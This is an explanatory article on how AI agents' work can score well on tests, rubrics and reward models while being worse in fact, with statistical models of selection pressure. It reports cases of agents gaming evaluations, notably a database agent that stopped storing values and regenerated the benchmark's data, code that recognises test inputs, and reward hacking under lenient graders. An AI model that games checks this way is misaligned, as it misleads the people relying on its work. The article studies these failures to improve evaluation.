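# Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects in the work of AI agents

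## Acceptance criteria as imperfect measures of an agent's work

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. The name now covers almost any case in which people rely on a measure and it stops tracking what they cared about. The work of AI agents is one such case. An agent here is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, writing files and running code. People seldom have time to study everything an agent produces, so they accept or reject it by stated conditions such as a test suite, a rubric or a checklist. Work that meets these conditions is often worse than its score suggests, for reasons that differ from case to case.

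### A database that stored no values

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a story from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, about a coding agent that sped up a key-value store, a simple database in which programs save values under keys and look them up later. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data.

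*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language-model agents repeatedly plan, write and criticise a database, while a benchmark measures each version. Throughput, the number of operations per second, did not improve for about twelve rounds, then rose roughly sixfold. A reviewer who found the gain surprising read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests. The benchmark, a standard one called YCSB, generates its test values by a formula from the key and a small seed. The agent's version kept a 16-byte seed for each key, discarded the value, and recomputed it whenever the benchmark requested it. The recomputed bytes were correct, so the correctness tests passed, and the entire workload fitted in memory because the values were not stored. Liu and colleagues had chosen key-value stores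 partly because correctness there can be checked by comparing bytes, which should leave an agent little room for fake optimizations.

The store's code is the *deliverable*, the finished product an agent hands over. The *acceptance criterion* is the stated condition for accepting or scoring the deliverable, here a set of correctness tests plus a throughput measurement. The *grader* is whatever applies the criterion. Here it is a benchmark program, but in other tasks it may be a person with a rubric or a language model acting as judge. The grader reports a *score*, M. The deliverable's *quality*, G, is how good it is for the person who asked for it.

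The *gap* is M − G, the amount by which the score overstates the quality, and it is meaningful only when both are on the same scale. For the database, one could measure both as speed relative to the old version, counting only reads that return the user's own data. M is then about 6, and G is about 0 for anyone whose values do not follow the benchmark's formula, since nobody can regenerate an invoice or a photograph from a 16-byte seed.

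G can't be determined from the criterion alone. The reviewer assessed it by reading the code. Another way to assess it is to use a *held-out check*, a test or rubric for the same requirements that the agent never sees and that nobody uses to choose the work.

### What the criterion left out

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, traces the failure to two defects that can occur in any evaluation. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The specification did not require the store to keep the values its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of this requirement either. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions an evaluation assumes and the conditions of real use ("model" here means the assumed operating environment,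 not an AI model). The benchmark used predictable values, although values in real use may not be predictable. Fixing one gap does not close the other. A more realistic workload would not have added the missing requirement to the specification, and a better specification would not have made the test values less predictable.

In other cases, only one of the two defects is present. An optimizer working on a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network that divides its work among many subnetworks, improved its load-balancing score by sending no traffic to some of the subnetworks. Krentsel and colleagues consider this purely a requirement gap, because the stated objective left out the requirement that every subnetwork receive work.

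A second database from Liu and colleagues' runs is closer to the opposite case. Its index had no hash function, the step that normally spreads keys over the available slots. The keys in the test data happened to be dense integers, so each key could serve as its own slot number, and the database ran fast. With text keys, or integers with large gaps between them, different keys would have landed in the same slot and the database would have returned wrong results without warning. Liu and colleagues add that if the user's real keys are also dense integers, the right response is to write that into the specification, which makes the same code a fair specialization. Quality depends on what the user needs, so inspecting the code alone cannot determine G.

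Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, in which the grader passes work that breaks a written requirement under the conditions the evaluation assumes, usually because the tests do not cover every case. A sound formal proof can close this gap. They argue that no such proof is available for the requirement and model gaps in an open and changing world, except in narrow cases such as an 8-bit adder from which people want only the right sum.

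These faults all exist in the criterion before any agent starts work. They do not by themselves make M exceed G, and people have long used criteria with many such faults and got good results.

### Why incomplete criteria work for people

A person who can write a fast data store that passes the tests almost always knows that it has to keep the data written to it. The skill needed to pass the tests, along with ordinary care, also produces the qualities that the tests leave out. A passing score is therefore good evidence of those qualities, although it does not measure them. The criterion is only correlated with quality, and the correlation depends on the kind of worker who usually does the work.

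Liu and colleagues use the term "engineering common sense" for what people supply without being asked. In one small example of its absence, they gave their pipeline a specification with an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable system used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within thirty seconds of the start of the evaluation, because the agent had sized one index to fill the whole budget. The specification had no requirement to leave headroom; its author had assumed that any reasonable implementation would. Once they added an explicit headroom field, the same agent left about 15% free.

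Krentsel and colleagues generalise the point. Human developers read a specification using local knowledge, contact with the people who want the software, and experience of what goes wrong after release. Agents know a great deal from training, but nobody can count on them to apply it where the written criterion gives no guidance. The argument is plausible and fits the cases, but it rests on those cases rather than on a direct comparison. Krentsel and colleagues did not give people and agents the same task and count the shortcuts, and they say only that human developers "may be less susceptible". People also learn to work to a test when enough depends on it, as pupils do when schools drill them for an examination. Using an agent changes how far one can rely on the correlation between meeting the criterion and doing the intended work.

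### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

The problem persists with stronger models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the hand-graded work Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 percentage points higher.

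Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous round, define such a percentage as the share of rubric items that the work satisfied. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, Epoch would have returned the work on every task for revision, or refused it, had an employee submitted it. In one task GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model in the November round, ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their token budget (the amount of text each may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The write-up presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up first, but few people would think to include that check in a rubric.

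The 17 points show that two agents can score similarly on M and differ considerably in something much closer to G, although they are not strictly a gap, because the index and the rubric use different scales. A total can also hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier Astra 166 on the index and the earlier Fable 164, yet Astra led on mathematics while Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Part of the 17 points may therefore reflect which kinds of work Epoch does. The October round also had only eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so one unusual result can shift an average by several points.

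Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. For example, benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. A difference in averages is not enough to distinguish these mechanisms.

### Four variants and three diagnoses

The usual classification of such mechanisms comes from Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI alignment. He proposed in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that there are at least four ways in which a proxy measure fails when people optimize for it. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, as Garrabrant recounts in MIRI's *New paper*. In the paper, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse,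 brought about by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. Applied to deliverables, their four variants come to this:

- *Regressional.* Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors of measurement. If a language-model judge scores twenty drafts of a market report and the client takes the top one, the winner is probably a good draft and probably also one that the judge overrated.
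- *Extremal.* High-scoring work can lie outside the *calibrated region*, the range of work on which somebody actually observed the link between score and quality. A rubric with points for cited sources may have sorted reports well when they cited between five and thirty, and be useless for one that cites four hundred.
- *Causal.* The person in charge acts on the score, or on something that merely accompanies quality, and the quality stays where it was. A team lead who has noticed that careful code changes come with long descriptions orders the agent to write long descriptions, and gets the same code with more text on top.
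- *Adversarial.* An agent with a different goal acts on its knowledge of the criterion. A coding agent under pressure to pass writes a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the answers the tests look for.

Three of these diagnoses are enough for agents' work, because the causal variant rarely occurs alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the label depends on who intervenes. A teacher who alters grades produces a causal effect if the teacher also uses those grades to make decisions, but an adversarial effect if someone else does. The scheme also classes the cobra effect as adversarial. It is named after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed the snakes. The breeders manipulated the measure causally, but in response to an incentive someone else had set. Agents are usually in the breeders' position. The person who delegates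 seldom touches the deliverable or the score, whereas the agent can change both, and typically does so because a pass brings a reward. The remaining causal cases are mistakes like the team lead's, which a better instruction fixes.

An agent can have "a different goal" without malice, since it need only pursue M when a person wants G. Krentsel and colleagues stress that an agent can exploit an evaluation without deception or intent to evade it. On this reading, the key-value store looks adversarial, since Liu and colleagues report that the agent had noticed how the benchmark made its values. But a blind search that kept whichever version ran fastest might have produced the same code, and then the diagnosis would be less clear.

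### Selection pressure

A flawed criterion does little harm until people or procedures push scores up. How hard they push is called *selection pressure*. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold c, where the person in charge admits only states of the world in which the metric M is at least c. A pass mark for deliverables works the same way, and raising it increases the pressure. In agents' work, the pressure comes in three forms.

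*Best-of-n* means producing n attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. It acts like a threshold, though nobody sets one. If the attempts are independent and no two scores tie, the best of four sits on average at the 80th percentile of what the agent produces, and the best of 99 at the 99th. An agent can easily make extra attempts, so the selection pressure can become high without anyone deciding that it should.

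In *repeated revision*, the agent submits a version, gets back errors or a score, changes the work and submits again. Krentsel and colleagues point out that every failed test, error trace and benchmark figure reveals a little more about what the grader rewards, so the grader both guides the work and evaluates it. Liu and colleagues compare the grader to a loss function, the quantity that a learning algorithm minimizes. Human programmers also revise against tests, but agents do so orders of magnitude faster. The key-value store was the product of such a loop, after a dozen rounds in which honest improvements brought no further gains.

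Training optimizes an agent for graders' scores before the agent receives a user's task. Developers adjust the model to make the kinds of work that scored well more likely, and the habits it picks up carry over to tasks whose criteria nobody had yet written. A user who writes a new checklist cannot see how strongly training has already optimized the agent for scores, or which graders gave them.

Training, revision and best-of-n selection can all affect a single deliverable. For example, a trained agent revises its work against the tests in each of fifty parallel attempts, and the user keeps the attempt with the highest score. Revision and training can fit the work to the grader because they change what the agent produces, while best-of-n selection on its own only picks among existing attempts.

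## Regressional effects: the best-scoring work was partly lucky

In the earlier example, the client keeps the highest-scoring of twenty drafts of a market report, and the judge scores each draft out of 100. The winner's score will overstate its quality even if the judge's scores are right on average, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The noise model and the shrinkage rule

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional effect as M = G + E, where E is normally distributed noise. We assume the noise averages zero, so the judge is neither lenient nor harsh overall, and is independent of G, so the judge is as likely to overrate a poor draft as a good one. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(E). The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality, Var(G) / Var(M). It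 runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement.

The client knows the score and wants to know the quality. If quality is normally distributed too, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line through the mean, and its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Noise is unrelated to quality, so the covariance is simply Var(G), and the slope equals the reliability:

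expected quality = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

This is called the *shrinkage rule* because it pulls every score towards the mean. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, credits it to a 1947 statistics textbook by Kelley. When the reliability is 1, the estimate equals the score, and when it is 0, the estimate for every draft is the mean. The rule's linear form depends on roughly normal errors, and errors with heavier tails behave differently.

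### Twenty drafts and a hundred

Suppose the quality of the agent's drafts has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's noise also has a standard deviation of 10. The scores then have a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, a standard deviation of about 14.1, and a reliability of 0.5. Because quality and noise vary equally, on average half of a high-scoring draft's lead over the mean comes from quality and half from noise.

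The expected maximum of n normal draws has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. The highest of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. Multiplying these values by 14.1 gives the winner's expected score, and the shrinkage rule then gives the winner's expected quality.

| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Gap | Quality of the truly best draft |
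|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 67.3 | 7.3 | 70.3 |
| 20 | 86.4 | 73.2 | 13.2 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 17.7 | 85.1 |

The best of 20 drafts scores about 86, but its true quality is about 73. The best of 100 scores about 95, and its true quality is about 78. Going from 20 drafts to 100 therefore adds about four and a half points both to the quality of the work and to the gap between score and quality. Under this model the two always grow together, because each extra point of score is split between quality and luck in a fixed proportion. A client who sees the gap grow with the number of attempts therefore doesn't yet have evidence of anything worse than noise.

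Noise does make the chosen draft worse. A perfect judge would have picked a draft worth about 79 from the first 20, slightly better than the noisy judge's pick from all 100. A noisier judge would pick a worse draft and give it a higher score. If the noise had a standard deviation of 17.3, reliability would be 0.25, and the top-scoring draft of 20 would score about 97 and be worth about 69.

Applying the rule also requires choosing the right mean. Brennan points out that a person has as many regressed estimates as groups they belong to, and the same holds for drafts. At the same reliability, a score of 86 regresses to 73 if the agent's drafts average 60 and to 80.5 if they average 75.

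### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Economists call this effect the *winner's curse* when it occurs in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the company that most overestimated the field tends to win and overpay. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for decisions in general. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

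A judge is unbiased if its errors on any given draft average out to zero over many gradings. Among the drafts that won, the errors still tend to be favourable, because such errors helped those drafts to win. Brennan gives the exact condition in the theory of testing: the expected error is zero for any group of people, provided that nobody chose the group by its scores.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes an extreme case, taken from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which all the options are equally good and only their estimates differ. The highest estimate is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high with three options, and about 2 with thirty. Reliability is zero in this case, so the winner's entire lead is estimation error.

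Smith and Winkler's correction combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are. For the drafts, this amounts to the shrinkage rule. When all scores are equally noisy, shrinking them does not change their order, so the client should still take the top draft but expect less of it.

### Errors that a second grading removes, and errors that it repeats

The judge in the example is inconsistent. If it graded the winning draft again from scratch, the new score would on average be about 73, because the luck that helped the draft win would not recur. Averaging four independent gradings would halve the standard deviation of the noise to 5 and raise reliability to 0.8. A draft that averaged 80 over four gradings would have an estimated true quality of 76, compared with about 73 for a draft that scored 86 in a single grading.

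A test suite makes a different kind of error. It usually gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, so wrong or incomplete tests usually produce the same error each time. Standard estimates of reliability can miss such errors. As Brennan explains, classical test theory defines a "true score" as the average over repeated measurements, so an error shared by every repetition counts as part of the true score. A perfectly repeatable test suite therefore has a reliability of 1 by that standard, even though it may be a far less reliable measure of quality.

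OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, gives an idea of how common such fixed errors are. The benchmark takes its tasks from the history of real software projects and grades each solution by running tests. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Investigator agents with access to each project's code then examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each suspect task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

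Most of the faults lower scores because they can make correct work fail. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions, some prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and some prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. Only tests with low coverage, which miss part of the requested feature, let incomplete work pass. Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review.

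Faults that lower the average score still add luck to a selection. If a test requires a function name that the prompt doesn't give, only the attempts that happen to guess it pass, and best-of-n selects a lucky guess over better code. Such guesses and gaps in test coverage may matter a good deal at the top of the ranking. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass at least 56 broken ones to reach that rate, or 105 by the engineers' count.

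Running the same tests again would repeat all these errors. Only a different check of the same requirements, such as new tests or a person reading the code, would have a separate set of errors.

### Luck that builds up over repeated selection

Many agent systems repeatedly select on the same small set of test items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how this affects the score. In their experiments, a small language model follows a written instruction, such as one to sort bank customers' messages by topic. In each generation, a model proposes four rewrites of the instruction, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction on a selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

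In the pre-registered runs, the final score on a selection set of 16 items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task and the model. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. With 16 items, the inflation of the current instruction's score, measured against that of the starting instruction, grew over time, averaging 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. The inflation came from choosing instructions by their scores on the selection set. The proposing model could not write instructions to suit that set, because it took its examples of mistakes from a separate pool of items.

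The build-up slows down because an instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score, which makes it harder to beat. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. With 16 items, the changes that the loop accepted in the first generation overstated their benefit by 9.1 points on average. Changes accepted later, which had to beat an instruction that had itself won a selection, overstated theirs by 5.2 points on average. Hu and Tang consider these figures consistent with lock-in but did not isolate it as the cause.

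This kind of loop can also make the work steadily worse, which choosing among drafts cannot do. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. About one rewrite in six will still score better than the current instruction, and the average accepted rewrite will appear to raise accuracy by half as much as it actually lowers it. If the loop draws fresh test items for each generation, true performance gradually falls while every accepted change looks like an improvement. Hu and Tang identify this as regressional Goodhart.

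Hu and Tang's own runs showed a milder effect. On the bank messages, the reported score rose by 12.5 points in loops with 16 selection items, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points lower, which is within the margin of error. On a task of classifying questions, held-out accuracy rose by about 14 points, so the work improved while the gap widened, as it does with the drafts. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, gave the most misleading figures. Starting from its own best program, with 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25 points on each of these tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang tested no coding or other agentic tasks. They expect the winner's curse to be larger where runs of the same agent vary by chance, because that variation adds noise.

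### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

The best evidence on how much of the gap in real deliverables is noise comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In a March 2026 report, it compared the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or code changes, that agents had written for 95 reported issues. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

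Maintainers are noisy graders too. To measure the noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The patches had been selected by one fallible decision and many failed a second, which is the regressional effect in human code. Noise may not be the only reason for the rejections, because the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on and were looking at old issues. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable state, so much of the disagreement concerned the finishing touches.

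METR then expressed every acceptance rate as a share of the 68% baseline, so that an agent with 34% of its patches accepted counts as 50%. The tests' pass rate exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by an average of 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem despite passing the tests, others because they broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor but also drew more complaints that the core function did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Inconsistency among reviewers alone would not produce these differences.

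METR cautions that the result does not establish a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. It adds that better prompting might remove many of the complaints about style, and that models newer than the latest one in the study, which dates from September 2025, may do better. The adjusted shortfall ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so differences between projects may reflect differences between reviewers.

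### How much of the shortfall is noise

METR's averages imply that the tests passed about 58% of the agents' patches and that maintainers accepted about 23%, a raw shortfall of 35 points. The reviewers' inconsistency accounts for about 11 of those points. That figure is uncertain because the baseline, the share of good patches that maintainers accept, comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in it. Sampling error allows a true baseline of roughly 55% to 81%. The adjusted shortfall would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%. Inconsistent reviewing could explain the whole shortfall only if maintainers accepted just 39% of good patches, far below the rate METR observed.

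Random error in the tests does not explain the rest either. The regressional effect requires selection, and METR's averages cover all of the agents' attempts, with those that failed the tests counted as rejections. Across unselected work, errors that average zero cancel out. These tests erred almost entirely in one direction, often passing work that a maintainer would reject but seldom failing good work. When METR had maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue.

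An earlier, smaller METR study from August 2025 suggests why. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR read closely was ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so comparisons between passes and failures are rough. Formatting problems affected 75% of the patches that passed and 73% of those that failed, and inadequate documentation was nearly as common among the passes as among the failures. These results fit the idea that, for this agent, passing the tests was hardly any evidence of the care that usually accompanies a pass in human work.

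Noise therefore explains a substantial minority of METR's raw shortfall. Most of the shortfall comes from a constant tendency of the tests to overrate agents' patches. Repeated regrading with the same tests would not reveal this tendency.

### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that the regressional effect does not belong in the classification, because selection does not make the measure worse. A scout who recruits by height will miss the best basketball player, because height is an imperfect guide to ability. But height was imperfect before the scout used it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. On this view, "regressional Goodhart" is only the obvious fact that people cannot optimize something perfectly if they cannot measure it perfectly.

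The noise model supports much of this. Expected quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score, at 95 just as at 60, and the shrinkage rule works only because that relationship still holds after selection. The post concedes that the correlation between measure and goal usually falls at the top of the range. In the example it falls from 0.71 among all drafts to about 0.35 among the top 5% by score. Manheim and Garrabrant could point to that fall as the collapse that their definition requires. But the correlation falls because the remaining scores are close together, and the judge is just as accurate on these drafts as on the rest.

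People who accept work based on its score assume that scores match quality on average, but this stops being true when they use the scores to choose the work. A client who assumes that an unselected draft with a score of 60 has a quality of 60 is right on average. If the same client assumes that the highest-scoring of twenty drafts, with a score of 86, has a quality of 86, they overestimate its quality by 13 points on average, even though neither the judge nor the drafts have changed.

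The post favors reserving the name for failures "over and above" the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. That usage is reasonable, but it requires working out how large the inevitable error is. For the best of twenty drafts, a gap of 13 points would not be a failure in this sense, but a gap of 25 would need another explanation.

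## How error in the upper tail turns selection harmful

With the noisy judge of market reports, extra drafts widened the gap but did no harm. With some other kinds of error, each attempt past a certain number makes the chosen work worse on average, even though the agent and the grader haven't changed.

### Why independent normal noise does no such harm

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reduce the question to a single curve. Rank everything an agent might produce by score, and let Q(u) be the average quality of the work at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the average quality at the 99th percentile. The expected quality of the best of n attempts is then

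V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's quantile, and it concentrates near 1 as n grows. At n = 64, the winner has a nearly 50% chance of being above the 99th percentile. If Q never falls as u rises, then V(n) never falls as n rises. More selection can therefore do harm only if higher-scoring work is worse on average somewhere in the ranking.

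If the noise in the score is normal and independent of quality, selecting for higher scores can't lower expected quality. Expected quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of quality among work with that score, divided by the variance of the noise, and neither variance can be negative. This holds for any distribution of quality, whereas the shrinkage rule assumed a normal one.

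The reason is that larger errors are increasingly rare. Suppose two drafts got the same score, but one is a point better than the other. If the worse draft's score includes an error of t, the better one's includes an error of t − 1. Under normal noise with standard deviation σ, the smaller error is exp((2t − 1) / 2σ²) times as likely as the larger one, a ratio that grows with t. A higher score therefore favours the better draft more strongly. Gui and colleagues prove the same for any noise whose density has a concave logarithm. They also show that for any other noise, there is some mix of good and bad work where expected quality falls as the score rises over part of the range.

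### Error with heavy tails

Laplace noise is the borderline case. Its density falls by a constant factor for each extra point of error, so beyond a certain score, a higher score is no further evidence that a draft is good. Suppose half of an agent's drafts are good, good drafts score one point higher on average, and the noise has a Laplace scale of one point. However many drafts the client orders, the odds that the highest-scoring one is good never exceed e to 1, a probability of about 73%, so extra drafts eventually stop helping but do no harm.

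Heavier tails in the error do harm because they leave extreme scores with almost no information about quality. Student's t-distribution looks like the normal curve in the middle, but its tails thin out much more slowly, so an error of 50 is almost as likely as one of 49. The expected quality of the winner then gradually falls back to that of a draft picked at random. A speed benchmark could have such errors if its timer occasionally recorded almost no elapsed time. With enough runs, the version measured as fastest would be the one that the timer failed on.

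Gui and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts under t-distributed noise when each attempt is equally likely to be good or bad. It is 5 with one degree of freedom (the heaviest tail they considered), 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the noise hardly changed these numbers. A high overall correlation between score and quality didn't help much either. In their simulations with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell within 512 attempts at every correlation they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95.

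### Bad work whose scores vary more

Heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality can at worst make selection no better than a random pick. If the error is larger for bad work than for good work, selection can do worse than a random pick, even when all the errors are normally distributed. For example, a judge might score competent reports consistently but incompetent ones erratically, giving them low scores on average but high scores to a few fluent ones. Most of the very highest scores then go to incompetent reports. Gui and colleagues simulated this with noise that shrank as quality rose. In one of the simulations where selection backfired, the grader still ordered random pairs of items correctly 83% of the time.

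Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when the turn comes for problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n picks a right answer exactly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Let μc and σc be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μw and σw those of wrong answers, with both sets of scores normally distributed. The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. For small n the means dominate, so if μc > μw, accuracy rises at first. For large n the standard deviations dominate, so if σw > σc, accuracy eventually falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives

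n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With a mean difference of 1 and a spread difference of 0.3, the exponent is 1 / 0.18, or 5.56, and n* is about 259. If the spread difference is 0.5 instead, the exponent is 2 and n* is about 7. If it is 0.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to reach in practice.

n* marks roughly where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, and Yano and colleagues note that this is not exactly where accuracy peaks. It matched the observed peak in their simulations, but the match depends on more than the two differences. Suppose half of the answers are right and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. A direct calculation then puts the peak at about 5 attempts for a spread difference of 0.5, close to the formula. For a difference of 0.3, accuracy peaks at about 16 attempts with 71%, has slipped to 64% by 259, and gets back down to 50% only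 at around 3,000. The formula is good for telling whether trouble is likely to come after ten attempts or after billions, and less good for deciding when to stop.

### How often real graders show this

Yano and colleagues looked for the pattern in real scores, using 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, graded them. In 71% of cases, the wrong answers had the lower mean score and the larger variance. Despite this, overall best-of-n accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 for all four reward models with tabulated results. With one of them, it rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems that they classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 16% to 5%.

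The pattern is common but the harm is not, probably for at least two reasons. First, when the difference in spread is small, selection turns harmful only far beyond 8,192. Second, the scores are not quite normally distributed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail on the low side than on the high side, so much of the extra variance comes from wrong answers with scores too low to be selected.

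Gui and colleagues also found that harm was rare and concentrated in code. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-ranked eighth of answers was worse than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With three of those six reward models, accuracy fell from the second answer onwards, and by the 32nd it had dropped by 8 to 17 percentage points.

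### A learned verifier against running the code

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared a learned verifier, which estimates a program's quality from its features, with a grader that runs the program. Each of their 60 tasks hides a target program of four steps, drawn from six operations such as "add one" and "square". A candidate program's quality is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the target's. The learned verifier is a simple regression on which operations a program contains, which operations are adjacent and how long the program is. They fitted it to 1,000 labelled random programs per task.

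A single random program had an average quality of 0.079. When the learned verifier selected the program, quality peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048, while the verifier's score for the selected programs kept rising. When execution was used to select the program, quality rose to 0.831. This rise was almost guaranteed, because here the score and the quality are the same quantity. Selection by the learned verifier reached 64% of the quality of selection by execution at n = 16, but only 13% at n = 2,048. The extra selection had therefore lost most of the earlier gain, though the selected programs were still slightly better than a random one.

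The fall may be partly due to the small setting, which has only 1,296 possible targets. Reddy and Karmakar ran a preregistered repeat of the experiment in a domain of about ten billion programs. The learned verifier again fell far behind execution, reaching about a third of execution's result at n = 4,096, but the quality of its choices levelled off instead of dropping. They also tested language-model judges on real programming problems. A weak judge fell behind execution as n grew, while a stronger one held up significantly better.

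### Lenient and strict graders in training

Selection goes wrong when a grader wrongly credits bad work and so puts it at the top of the ranking. Wrongly rejecting good work mostly just wastes good attempts. The same asymmetry appears in training, where the agent can learn to produce whatever the grader overrates.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured it in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. A small language model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward depends on whether it cites the features that actually decided the case. They trained the model against deliberately flawed graders and recorded the *damage*, meaning how far its true reward ended below that of a model trained with the exact grader. The damage was roughly

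damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the probability that the flawed grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, and u is the share of training steps in which the grader did not give every attempt the same score, since the model learns nothing when they all tie. The slope β was 1.81 for lenient graders, whose scores are too high on average, and 0.77 for strict ones, whose scores are too low. If a grader gets one comparison in five wrong (s = 0.2) and no step ends in a complete tie (u = 1), the loss is 0.36 for a lenient grader and 0.15 for a strict one, on a scale where training with the exact grader reached 0.87.

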